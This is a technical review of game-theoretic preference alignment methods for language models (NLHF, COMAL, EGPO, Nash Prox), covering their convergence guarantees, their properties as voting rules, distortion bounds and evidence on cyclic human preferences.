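An uneven reference can move the equilibrium further from the von Neumann winner, even when preferences have no cycle. Suppose there are two responses and 60% of people prefer A to B. The von Neumann winner always answers A. A's win rate against any policy is 0.1 higher than B's, so with τ at 0.1 the equilibrium multiplies the reference odds of A by e, about 2.7. With a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives A a probability of 73%. If the reference gives A only 1%, training that converges exactly to the equilibrium still gives A only 2.7%, and a policy that always answers A beats the trained policy 59.7% of the time.

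In this example, A overtakes B only when τ is below about 0.022. At the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, A's probability would be 99.96%. But a language model can assign far less than 1% of its probability to a whole style of answer. At τ = 0.008, a response with a ten-point lead still ends up with less than half the probability if its reference probability is below about 1 in 270,000.

A developer may accept this because the penalty also guards against errors in the preference model. But the trained policy no longer has the property that motivated the method, since some other policies can beat it more than half the time.

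### Moving the reference policy

Two papers from October 2024 keep the penalty but move the reference. They solve the regularised game, make its equilibrium the new reference policy, and repeat. Each move has the form

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_new) / τ).

This is the multiplicative-weights update with step size 1/τ, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. That reverses the drift. The distance to the von Neumann winner now falls by at least KL(π_new ‖ π_old), so every move that changes the policy brings it closer. Optimisation researchers call this a proximal point step. In the A, B, C example, with a step size of 1 from equal probabilities, the updates compare as follows:

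| Update | A | B | C | Distance to the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0872 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.356 | 0.0883 |
| Proximal point | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.356 | 0.0861 |

The proximal step also raises C most, but it already favours B over A because it takes C's coming rise into account.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) solves each regularised game with an update that has two KL penalties, one for leaving the reference, called the magnet, and one for leaving the current policy. With a small enough step size η, every update divides the bound on the distance to the regularised equilibrium by 1 + ητ. This constant-factor convergence is the linear rate claimed in the abstract, but it applies only within each regularised game. The theorem that the successive equilibria approach the von Neumann winner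 gives no rate.

To save memory, the practical algorithm departs from this theory by using one frozen copy of the model, π_old, as both the magnet and the opponent, and replacing it at fixed intervals. Training against π_old with a penalty for moving away from it has a known solution, π(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π_old) / τ), which is the multiplicative-weights update again. So if training converges within each interval, the practical version loses the feature that prevents circling.

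COMAL, Liu and Oikonomou's method, moves the reference in the same way and accepts any solver for the inner games. Its last policy provably converges to a von Neumann winner, again with no proven rate, if the solver is exact and some von Neumann winner uses every response the starting model can give. The second assumption is unrealistic for language models, because any response the winner uses must tie with it, and a starting model can produce gibberish that loses almost every comparison. The assumption also fails when there is a Condorcet winner. However, the shrinking distance doesn't depend on this assumption, so it may be stronger than necessary.

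Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues compared COMAL with five other methods on three responses that beat each other in a cycle, with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplicative weights, SPPO and repeated IPO circled the von Neumann winner. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that nearly always gave a single response. INPO converged to the wrong policy, and only COMAL reached the von Neumann winner.

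### Looking one step ahead

Solving a whole game before each update takes a lot of computation. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) describes a method that needs less. The algorithm makes a trial update to get a provisional policy, then returns to the starting policy and updates it using win rates against the provisional one. In the A, B, C example without a penalty, two such steps give 0.320, 0.324 and 0.356, almost exactly the proximal point result.

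EGPO keeps a fixed reference, so it converges to the regularised equilibrium. If the win rates are exact, each update multiplies the bound on the policy's distance from this equilibrium by 1 − ητ. Random errors in the win rates leave this factor unchanged but add a fixed term to the bound, so the policy may stop short of the equilibrium.

A small penalty also brings EGPO close to the von Neumann winner. Zhou and colleagues measure closeness by the duality gap, which in this game is twice the best rival's win rate, minus one. A gap of 0.1 means the best rival wins 55% of the time. With a uniform reference over n responses and τ set to ε/(4 log n), the last policy's gap falls below ε after a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε. The guarantees for SPO and SPPO require about 1/ε² updates and apply only to the average policy.

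Unlike the Nash-MD bound, these rates depend on the number of responses, n, because the step size must stay below about 1/(2n). With 1,000 responses and τ at 0.01, halving the bound on the distance takes about 139,000 updates, and a language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses. The method also requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible ones, most of which would be meaningless text. Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current model, with its sampling made more random.

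Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop the penalty. They analyse optimistic multiplicative weights, which predicts the next win rates from the last two sets. After an initial phase, its last policy converges linearly to the von Neumann winner. But they too assume a von Neumann winner that gives every response a positive probability.

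### From probabilities to parameters

The guarantees so far treat each response's probability as a separate number that training can adjust freely. In a neural network, the same parameters affect every response to every prompt. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies this more realistic setting, with noisy gradients estimated from samples.

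They first analyse online IPO, which amounts to plain self-play with a KL penalty. Its last policy converges with high probability if the penalty is strong enough. They leave open whether the penalty must be that strong, but in small simulations with a weak penalty, the policy's exploitability rose and fell during training.

Their remedy adds a second penalty, for moving away from a recent version of the policy. This makes each inner game more strongly regularised and easier to solve. The recent version is updated during training while the original reference stays fixed, so the method still aims at the regularised equilibrium, but the original penalty no longer has to exceed a minimum. In the general case with many prompts, halving the error takes about four times as many updates and sixteen times as many comparisons. The proof also assumes that the gradient is close to zero only when the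 policy is hard to exploit, so that training can't get stuck at a bad policy. Tiapkin and colleagues verify this for some mathematically convenient policies, but nobody knows whether it holds for large language models. Nash Prox, the practical version, replaces the recent policy with a moving average of the model's past parameters.

The guarantees for the last policy compare as follows:

| Method | Converges to | Rate | Main assumptions |
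|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic preference optimization | Von Neumann winner | None given; linear within each regularised game | Freely adjustable probabilities |
| COMAL | Von Neumann winner | None given | Exact solution of each game; a winner that uses every response |
| EGPO | Regularised equilibrium | Linear | Freely adjustable probabilities; exact win rates |
| EGPO with a small penalty | Duality gap below ε | About 1/ε updates | The same, and a uniform reference |
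| Proximal point method behind Nash Prox | Regularised equilibrium | About 1/ε² updates for error ε | Training can't get stuck at a bad policy |

### Responses that training never sees

Most of these results also assume that the preference probabilities are known, but in practice an algorithm learns only about the responses it samples. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game and prove that, because of this limit, INPO remains exploitable by a constant amount unless the number of samples grows exponentially with 1/τ. When τ is 0.01, their bound means that the policy can still be that exploitable, with 95% probability, after about 900 million samples. Lowering the penalty τ to get closer to the von Neumann winner can therefore make the target much harder to find.

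Their algorithm, ENPO, trains a second policy to explore by looking for responses where the data so far leave the most uncertainty about the current policy. ENPO removes the exponential dependence, but its guarantee covers either a mixture of all the policies or the best one among them, so the last policy again has no guarantee. Finding the best one would require knowing each policy's duality gap.

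Nan and colleagues tested a simplified version, DENPO, on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its main advantage was stability at large step sizes. With steps eight times the default, DENPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while INPO reached 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%. At the default step size, INPO did slightly better, with 45.8% against DENPO's 44.3%. The training feedback came from a reward model, so, as with DNO, the experiment didn't test the method on cyclic preferences.

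Hosseini and colleagues avoid circling because their inference-time method only has to solve a small game among sampled responses. One version, Best-of-Nash, solves it exactly. The other, Nash Mirror Descent, uses self-play and returns the average policy. Averaging takes little compute because each policy is a short list of probabilities over the samples rather than a neural network.

With 64 samples per prompt, Best-of-Nash raised a Llama 3 8B model's win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on the general-purpose HelpSteer2 dataset, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Nash Mirror Descent scored at most about two points lower. On summaries, both matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. This requires 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons for every prompt, and the method still can't recover a good response that the model almost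 never gives.

### What the experiments measured

Researchers have measured distance from equilibrium and exploitability in small artificial games, where they can compute the best rival. In the language-model experiments they report benchmark scores and win rates against particular models. The main comparisons are these:

| Method | Model | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic preference optimization | Gemma 2B | Against the starting model: 79.5% wins, 9.6% losses, the rest ties | GPT-4o |
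| COMAL | Qwen2 1.5B | Beat the best INPO checkpoint 51.3% of the time | The preference model used in training |
| EGPO | Gemma 2 2B | Beat magnetic preference optimization 50.6% to 53.1% of the time | The preference model used in training |
| Nash Prox | Gemma 3 4B | Beat online DPO 53.4% and online IPO 56.3% of the time | Gemma 3 27B |

COMAL's lead over INPO is within sampling error, which is about ±3.5 percentage points for 805 prompts. The two runs shared their first 12 iterations. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues then changed the reference policy for COMAL, but they also strengthened the penalty for moving away from the current policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reference. However, COMAL kept improving for longer than INPO, whose win rates fell after five passes through the prompts.

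Wang, Ma and colleagues tested magnetic preference optimization with a moving reference and with a fixed one, and the moving reference did clearly better. They take this as confirmation of the theory, but a moving reference could help even if the preferences contain no cycle, because a fixed one also limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The gains in Gemma's training were on safety prompts. On six general benchmarks, four rounds of training raised a Llama 3 8B model's average score only from 33.2 to 34.0.

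COMAL, EGPO and Nash Prox each performed best in their own designers' experiments, and results sometimes differ between papers. EGPO had the highest win rates in Zhou and colleagues' study, but its two-step update failed to stabilise training in Tiapkin and colleagues' simulations with neural networks. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of their language-model comparison because each configuration would have taken roughly 1,000 GPU-hours.

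Win rates against fixed opponents are also a poor guide to convergence, because a policy can beat a few opponents and still lose to others. In Tiapkin and colleagues' simulations online DPO diverged, yet Gemma trained with it beat Gemma trained with online IPO 52.8% of the time. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, Nash-MD beat the starting model slightly more often than magnetic preference optimization did (72.9% versus 71.9%), but lost to magnetic preference optimization head to head. A small duality gap is better evidence because, as Cai and colleagues explain, it guarantees that no rival can do much better than even against the policy.

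A more informative test would freeze the final model and train a new one to beat it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test in games about cooperation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to maximise its own payoff against a frozen 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. No result in the table above comes from this kind of test.

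In the preference game, if a new rival beat the frozen model 60% of the time, that would prove the frozen model is far from the von Neumann winner. A 50% win rate would prove much less, because the rival's training might have failed, as probably happened to the model that Munos and colleagues trained only to beat the starting model.

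## 2025: the equilibrium read as a voting rule

Voting theory can partly explain what a model would do at the equilibrium, whether or not training reaches it. A policy trained on many people's comparisons turns their preferences into a probability for each response, just as a voting rule with lotteries does. In January 2025 Maura-Rivero and colleagues worked out which rule NLHF follows and what properties that rule has. Other researchers then studied how much worse off the rule can leave the people whose preferences go into it.

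### The equivalence, with ties

If everyone has a strict preference between any two responses, a higher win rate always means a higher margin, so the policy that NLHF seeks is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' theorem extends this to people who are sometimes indifferent. Their payoff for response y against y′ is

P(y ≻ y′) + ½ · P(y ∼ y′),

where the second term is half the share of people who have no preference between the two. This payoff always equals (1 + margin)/2, because the people who prefer y, prefer y′ or don't mind add up to everyone.

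Counting ties as a half can change the equilibrium. Suppose 20% of people prefer A to B, 10% prefer B to A, and 70% have no preference. With ties counted as a half, A has a win rate of 55%, so the equilibrium policy always answers A. If the game counted only strict preferences, A would score 0.2 against B, B would score 0.1 against A, and each would score 0 against itself. The policy with the highest guaranteed score would then answer A a third of the time and B two-thirds, even though more people prefer A.

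In practice, a judge with no preference between two responses still has to choose one. If such judges choose at random, the recorded win rates already count them, on average, as half a vote for each response, and NLHF needs no change. If they tend to choose the first response shown, developers have to randomise the order.

The theorem covers only NLHF without a KL penalty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also compare a pretrained language model to random dictatorship, because such a model reproduces what people have written, with more votes for people who wrote more text. To the extent that the reference policy still resembles the pretrained model, a KL penalty pulls the result away from the equilibrium's voting rule and towards random dictatorship.

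### Three colours and a small language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Apart from the labels, this is the earlier five-person example in which reward fitting and the von Neumann winner disagree. Each colour gets a Borda point whenever a person prefers it to another colour:

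| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Reward fitting ranks responses by Borda score, so fully optimised RLHF always answers red, although three of the five people put blue first. NLHF answers blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find red counterintuitive, but there is a case for it, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. The rankings don't show whether the other three prefer blue to red strongly or only slightly.

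To test the prediction, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model without instruction tuning, for its favourite colour. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and a voter and recording which colour the voter preferred. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to these comparisons, and another with SPO, Swamy and colleagues' self-play algorithm, using win rates taken directly from the data. Neither run had a KL penalty.

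| Preferences | RLHF model answers | SPO model answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five people, red and blue only | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The five people, all three colours | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form an even cycle | Green, always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

In the cycle, the choice of green was arbitrary. All three colours have the same Borda score, so small chance differences in training decided which one got the highest reward.

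The last experiment repeats, on a language model, the test with known cyclic preferences that Swamy and colleagues ran on a problem with three options. It is a weak test because the von Neumann winner of an even cycle is an even mixture, and the steps taken to keep the SPO model exploring also push it towards an even mixture. The researchers raised a bonus for randomness and made a tenth of every batch an even sample of the three colours. The RLHF run had no such bonus. An uneven cycle would have shown whether the SPO model's even split came from the preferences or from these steps. Still, the bonus can't have been very strong, since the SPO model settled on blue in the other experiments.

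The first two rows of the table test "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the requirement that a choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two. Adding green flips the RLHF model from blue to red but leaves the SPO model unchanged, because blue is a Condorcet winner with or without green. In a cycle, the von Neumann winner can change as well. In the earlier example, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with 0.6, and C to A with 0.8. A model choosing only between A and B always answers A. Once C is available, it answers A one time in six and B half the time.

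Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a version of the requirement that applies to lotteries, from a 2020 paper by Brandl and Brandt. Under this version, the group's preference between two lotteries must not depend on options that neither lottery uses. The reversal is allowed because the group still prefers A to B after C is added, even though the best lottery now favours B.

### Condorcet and Smith consistency

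A method is Condorcet consistent if it always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. RLHF fails this test in the colour example, and the von Neumann winner always passes it.

When every possible text is a candidate, there may be no single response that beats all the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore also consider the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If someone asks for a summary of the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries, with no agreement about which is best. A Smith set always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, that response is the set's only member. A method is Smith consistent if it gives only responses from this set.

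Liu and colleagues prove that the von Neumann winner is Smith consistent if no two responses are exactly tied. Suppose that a policy p sometimes gives responses outside the Smith set. If all of its responses are outside, any member of the set beats it. Otherwise, let q be the policy that samples from p and resamples until the response is in the set. When p's response is in the set, q wins half the time, because both responses come from the same distribution. When p's response is outside, q wins more than half the time. So q beats p overall, and in either case p can't be a von Neumann winner.

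Liu and colleagues had shown earlier that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If the equilibrium is a single response, that response wins at least half the time against every other, so without ties it is the Condorcet winner. The equilibrium can't mix just two responses, because the better one would beat the mixture.

A cycle alone therefore doesn't produce a mixture. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium puts all its probability on the fourth. A response can also belong to the Smith set and get no probability. In another example with four responses, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and fourth, the third beats the first and fourth, and the fourth beats the first, all by two to one. All four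 belong to the Smith set because they form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives the first three a third each and the fourth nothing, because the fourth wins less than half the time (44%) against that mixture.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider any response from the Smith set adequate, which is a weak requirement. Suppose three people rank four responses A-B-C-D, D-A-B-C and C-D-A-B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so all four are in the Smith set, yet everyone prefers A to B. A method that always answers B here would be Smith consistent. The von Neumann winner does better by splitting its probability evenly between A, C and D. The Smith set can also be very large. Liu and colleagues note that in some models of random preferences, it almost certainly contains every response when there are many. They see this as a chance for NLHF to preserve support for every response,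 but Smith consistency rules nothing out when every response is in the set.

### Other payoffs, and preference models with errors

These properties don't depend on using win rates as payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replaced the win rate P(y ≻ y′) with Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ is a function that turns a probability into a number. The aim is again the policy with the highest guaranteed average payoff. If there are no ties and Ψ is continuous at 1/2, each property holds exactly under these conditions:

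| Property | Condition for t above 1/2 | Condition for t below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) |
| The same, plus mixing whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) |

Many functions qualify, and they don't have to increase everywhere. One is the log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are differences between scores, so the game reduces to finding the highest score, as in RLHF without a penalty.

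In the A, B, C cycle, ordinary win rates give the three responses probabilities of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, and log-odds give 0.15, 0.53 and 0.32. Kreweras's rule, which counts only which response wins each pair, gives each a third. All three rules are Smith consistent, so that property is no reason to prefer one set of probabilities over another. Singling out the win rate requires stronger conditions, such as the two that Brandl and colleagues used.

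The conditions also apply to errors in a learned preference model, because such a model is a distorted copy of the true win rates. It preserves Condorcet consistency if it gets every majority right and returns 50% for two identical responses, however wrong its other percentages are. Smith consistency also requires antisymmetry, meaning that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one. A model that reads one response before the other may violate this, because its output can depend on the order. Shi and colleagues list the preference models used by Munos and colleagues and in SPPO among those that don't guarantee antisymmetry.

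Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with majorities of 70%, and each of them beats D by 55% to 45%. A preference model gets the close contests right, but in the lopsided ones it underestimates the first response's win rate by ten percentage points. It returns 0.6 instead of 0.7, and 0.2 instead of 0.3, so every majority is still correct. If a player's response always comes first and the opponent picks A, B and C equally often, the model gives A, B and C each a win rate of (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 43%, and D a win rate of 45%. Always answering D guarantees the player at least 45% against any opponent, and no other policy guarantees as much. The solution of the game is therefore D, even though D loses to every other response.

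The proof of Smith consistency requires that a policy win exactly half the time against itself. Under this preference model, an even mixture of A, B and C wins only 43% of the time against itself, so a response from outside the Smith set can look safer. Developers can restore antisymmetry by running the model in both orders and averaging P(y ≻ y′) with 1 − P(y′ ≻ y). In this example, averaging recovers the correct values of 0.7 and 0.3.

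### How strongly people feel

Condorcet and Smith consistency depend only on which side has the majority. In the colour example, three people may barely prefer blue to red while the other two hate blue. To measure how much ignoring the strength of preferences can reduce average utility, Gölz and colleagues suppose that each response y gives each user a utility u(y) between 0 and 1. They judge a policy by the average utility of its responses across all users, and a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

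Comparisons carry some information about strength of feeling because people don't choose perfectly. In Gölz and colleagues' model, a user chooses x over y with probability

σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))),

where σ is the logistic function. The choice is close to a coin flip if the user values the two responses almost equally, and close to certain if the gap is wide. The number β controls how reliably choices follow utilities. It isn't the β that set the KL penalty in RLHF.

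Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.9. B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. At β = 5, the first group chooses A only 62% of the time, because its preference is weak, while the second chooses B 99% of the time. A wins 38% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner always answers B. At β = 50, even the first group chooses A 99% of the time. A now wins 60% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner always answers A. The winner switches from B to A at a β of about 16.

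So noise in individual choices helps here. If people always chose the response they liked better, comparisons would show only the direction of each preference, not how strong it is. Gölz and colleagues cite classic results in voting theory showing that any rule's distortion would then grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, which is enormous for a language model.

### Why NLHF loses at most a factor of about β/2

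If the logistic function were a straight line, the average win rate would reveal the difference in average utility exactly. The function is curved, but straight lines can bound it. Its slope is steepest in the middle, at 1/4. A line from the midpoint to the function's value at β has a smaller slope,

ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2) / β,

which is about 0.099 at β = 5. The steeper line limits how often a user who prefers x chooses it, and the shallower line does the same for a user who prefers y. Since utilities are never negative, both kinds of user satisfy

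σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β · (u(x)/4 − ℓ · u(y)).

Averaging over users turns the left-hand side into the win rate minus one half, and the utilities on the right into average utilities. Averaging again over the responses that two policies give extends the inequality to policies. Writing U(π) for the average utility of policy π, this gives

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)).

Now let π be the von Neumann winner and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. The von Neumann winner never loses, so the left-hand side is at least zero, and therefore

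U(π′) / U(π) ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The last fraction is close to 1 unless β is small, so the limit is about β/2.

Reward fitting compares each response with the pool, so its favourite may never face the best response directly. The proof for RLHF has to go through the pool and use the inequality twice, which squares the limit. Gölz and colleagues also construct populations in which RLHF without a KL constraint does worse than NLHF's limit at every β, by a factor that approaches two as β grows. Their formulas give these worst cases:

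| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 to 25 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 25 | 47 to 625 |

The RLHF figures also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. Another model on the list could be several times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one.

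If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than NLHF. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which β = 5 and one of many responses is special. About 2.5% of people value the special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group's near-certain choices exactly offset the large group's slight leanings, so across the population every response beats every other half the time. The comparisons therefore can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average utility is 0.025 and that of the others is 0.010.

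Collecting several comparisons from each user could help, because the small group would repeatedly choose the special response. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each is. NLHF can't benefit from this because it uses only the overall win rate for each pair, not who made each comparison.

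### With a KL constraint

Gölz and colleagues also study training with an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. NLHF keeps the same guarantee, by the same proof, because no policy within the limit, including the best one, beats its equilibrium.

RLHF can do far worse. Suppose β = 10 and 99.98% of people value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while the remaining 0.02% value B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all responses in the comparison pool are C, so A's and B's scores depend on how often they beat C. A wins 2.2 times in 10,000 and B wins 2.5 times, thanks to its few supporters, so B gets the higher score.

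This would do no harm if the policy could answer C, which has the highest score. But suppose the reference policy almost never gives C and splits its probability evenly between A and B. The KL limit then keeps the policy from choosing C, and RLHF gives B almost every time, even though A's average utility is 500 times B's. NLHF avoids this mistake because it compares A and B directly, and A wins that comparison 73% of the time.

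In examples like this, RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with β, and it is unbounded if developers sample the two responses in a pair in a correlated way. However, the example requires a comparison pool very different from the reference policy. If developers draw the pool from the reference policy, the only known lower bound on RLHF's distortion is about β, from the unconstrained case. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get.

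### What the guarantee assumes

Gölz and colleagues assume that 1% of the time, a user picks the worst possible response over the best. This gives a distortion of 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case, but it means the policy may deliver only 43% of the best average utility. If users make that mistake once in 10,000 choices, β is 9.2 and the figure falls to 22%. If each person in the example with the 60% and 40% groups values the response they like less at 0, NLHF at β = 50 always answers A, with an average utility of 0.06, when B would give 0.36. This sixfold loss is well within the guarantee, which allows up to a 25-fold loss at that β.

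The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 0.1 to every utility in that example would leave each comparison unchanged but lower the ratio from 6 to 2.9. The guarantee therefore requires a meaningful zero and utilities that can be compared between people.

It also assumes that β is the same for everyone. Comparisons alone can't distinguish a careful judge from one who feels strongly. If the 60% are careful judges who choose with β = 50, and the 40% choose with β = 5, A wins 60% of comparisons even though B is still better on average.

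The figures so far assume unlimited data, an exact equilibrium and a separate solution for each prompt. With limited data and one comparison per user, the number of users must be much larger than 1/μ², where μ is the probability of the rarest response in the pool. For 1,000 equally likely responses, 1/μ² is a million.

With the usual KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee for NLHF's policy holds only against policies that are no farther from the reference than it is. A heavy penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so the guarantee then gives little information about what the model could have achieved.

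Finally, a policy can maximise average utility and still give one group nothing. At β = 5, the von Neumann winner in the two-group example does so by always answering B, which gives the 60% a utility of zero. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the same guarantee can hold for several groups at once, including overlapping ones, if developers specify the groups in advance. The aim is for the required data and computation to grow only modestly with the number of groups. In the two-group example, any such guarantee would require the model to answer A some of the time, which lowers the overall average.

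## 2025 and 2026: how cyclic are real preferences?

The case for training towards an equilibrium instead of a high score rests partly on cycles in majority preferences. Without them, every prompt would have a response that no other response beats, and a well-chosen score could rank it first. Researchers have studied how often cycles occur using theorems about random rankings, votes from a public website and tests of model judges.

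### Cycles among many responses

The theorem of Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain as responses multiply depends on how people's rankings arise. The simplest version makes every ranking equally likely. The general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response i a positive weight λ_i. A person's first choice is response i with probability proportional to λ_i, their second choice comes from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

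1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on n.

The exponential follows from dividing the responses into separate groups of three. In both versions, how a person ranks one group is independent of how they rank another, so each group is another chance for a cycle. With three people and equally likely rankings, that chance is 5.6%. A hundred responses contain 33 separate groups, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 84%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.6%.

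But the chance that any particular three responses form a cycle stays at 5.6%, however many others there are, so there may well be no cycles among the best few. Liu and colleagues also show that a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the list grows, which would mean cycles among the best responses, but this result relies heavily on the limits on the weights. Under these limits, the best response is at most a fixed number of times as strong as the worst, so a longer list keeps adding serious rivals. Most of the texts a language model could produce, however, are not serious rivals to a good answer.

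Both results also concern a fixed panel of people, and the population behind the panel may have no cycles. In the Luce model, a random person prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry model with log λ as the score. If responses A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the population prefers A to B by two to one, B to C by two to one, and A to C by four to one. Scores fit these preferences perfectly, yet the majorities of three people drawn from this population form a cycle 2.5% of the time. The theorem concerns a long list of responses, over which such chance cycles accumulate. It gives a good reason to expect cycles in the votes of a small panel, but not in the preferences of a whole population, which developers want the preference model to estimate.

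### Odds that do not add up

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses these votes to test whether scores can represent people's preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one model beats another equal the difference between their scores, so the log-odds sum to zero around any loop of models. Xing splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can produce and a cyclic remainder, choosing the scores that make the remainder as small as possible.

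For the earlier cycle with win rates of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, the split is as follows if each pair counts equally:

| | Log-odds | Part that scores can produce | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Squaring the numbers and adding them up gives the cyclic part 83% of the total.

Xing started with 57,477 votes, dropped the ties and kept the pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some cyclicity, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting scores. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

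The excess over chance is therefore probably real, but it is small. After a correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, out of a possible one bit. The result also depends on how Xing treated ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. Counting them as half a win for each side raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06.

Preferences can have a cyclic part in this sense without a cycle of majorities. In an example adapted from Xing, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. Every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C. But the Bradley-Terry model can't fit these numbers, because if A beats B, the model requires A to beat C by more than B does. The cyclic share is 31%, about seven times the share in the Arena votes. As in the earlier five-person example, reward fitting puts B first although A beats every rival. So a poor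 Bradley-Terry fit doesn't by itself show that majorities form a cycle.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a failure of this milder kind in a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They suspected that people judge near-copies on the few details in which they differ, which makes the better one win more reliably than its score suggests. To test this, they multiplied the score difference by a number k that depends on how the two models are related:

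log-odds of i over j = k · (s_i − s_j).

With k set to 1 for unrelated models, the best-fitting k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other pairs from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

These multipliers create no majority cycles because k is positive, so the model with the higher score still wins the majority in every pair. But the log-odds no longer sum to zero around a loop that includes two related models, so this effect could account for some of the cyclic part that Xing measured. The ranking hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this effect, with no model moving more than three places.

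### Preference models that can represent cycles

If cycles were common, a model that can represent them should predict votes better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed one that costs about as much to run as a reward model. Their general preference model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers, a and b, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are

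a(y) · b(y′) − a(y′) · b(y).

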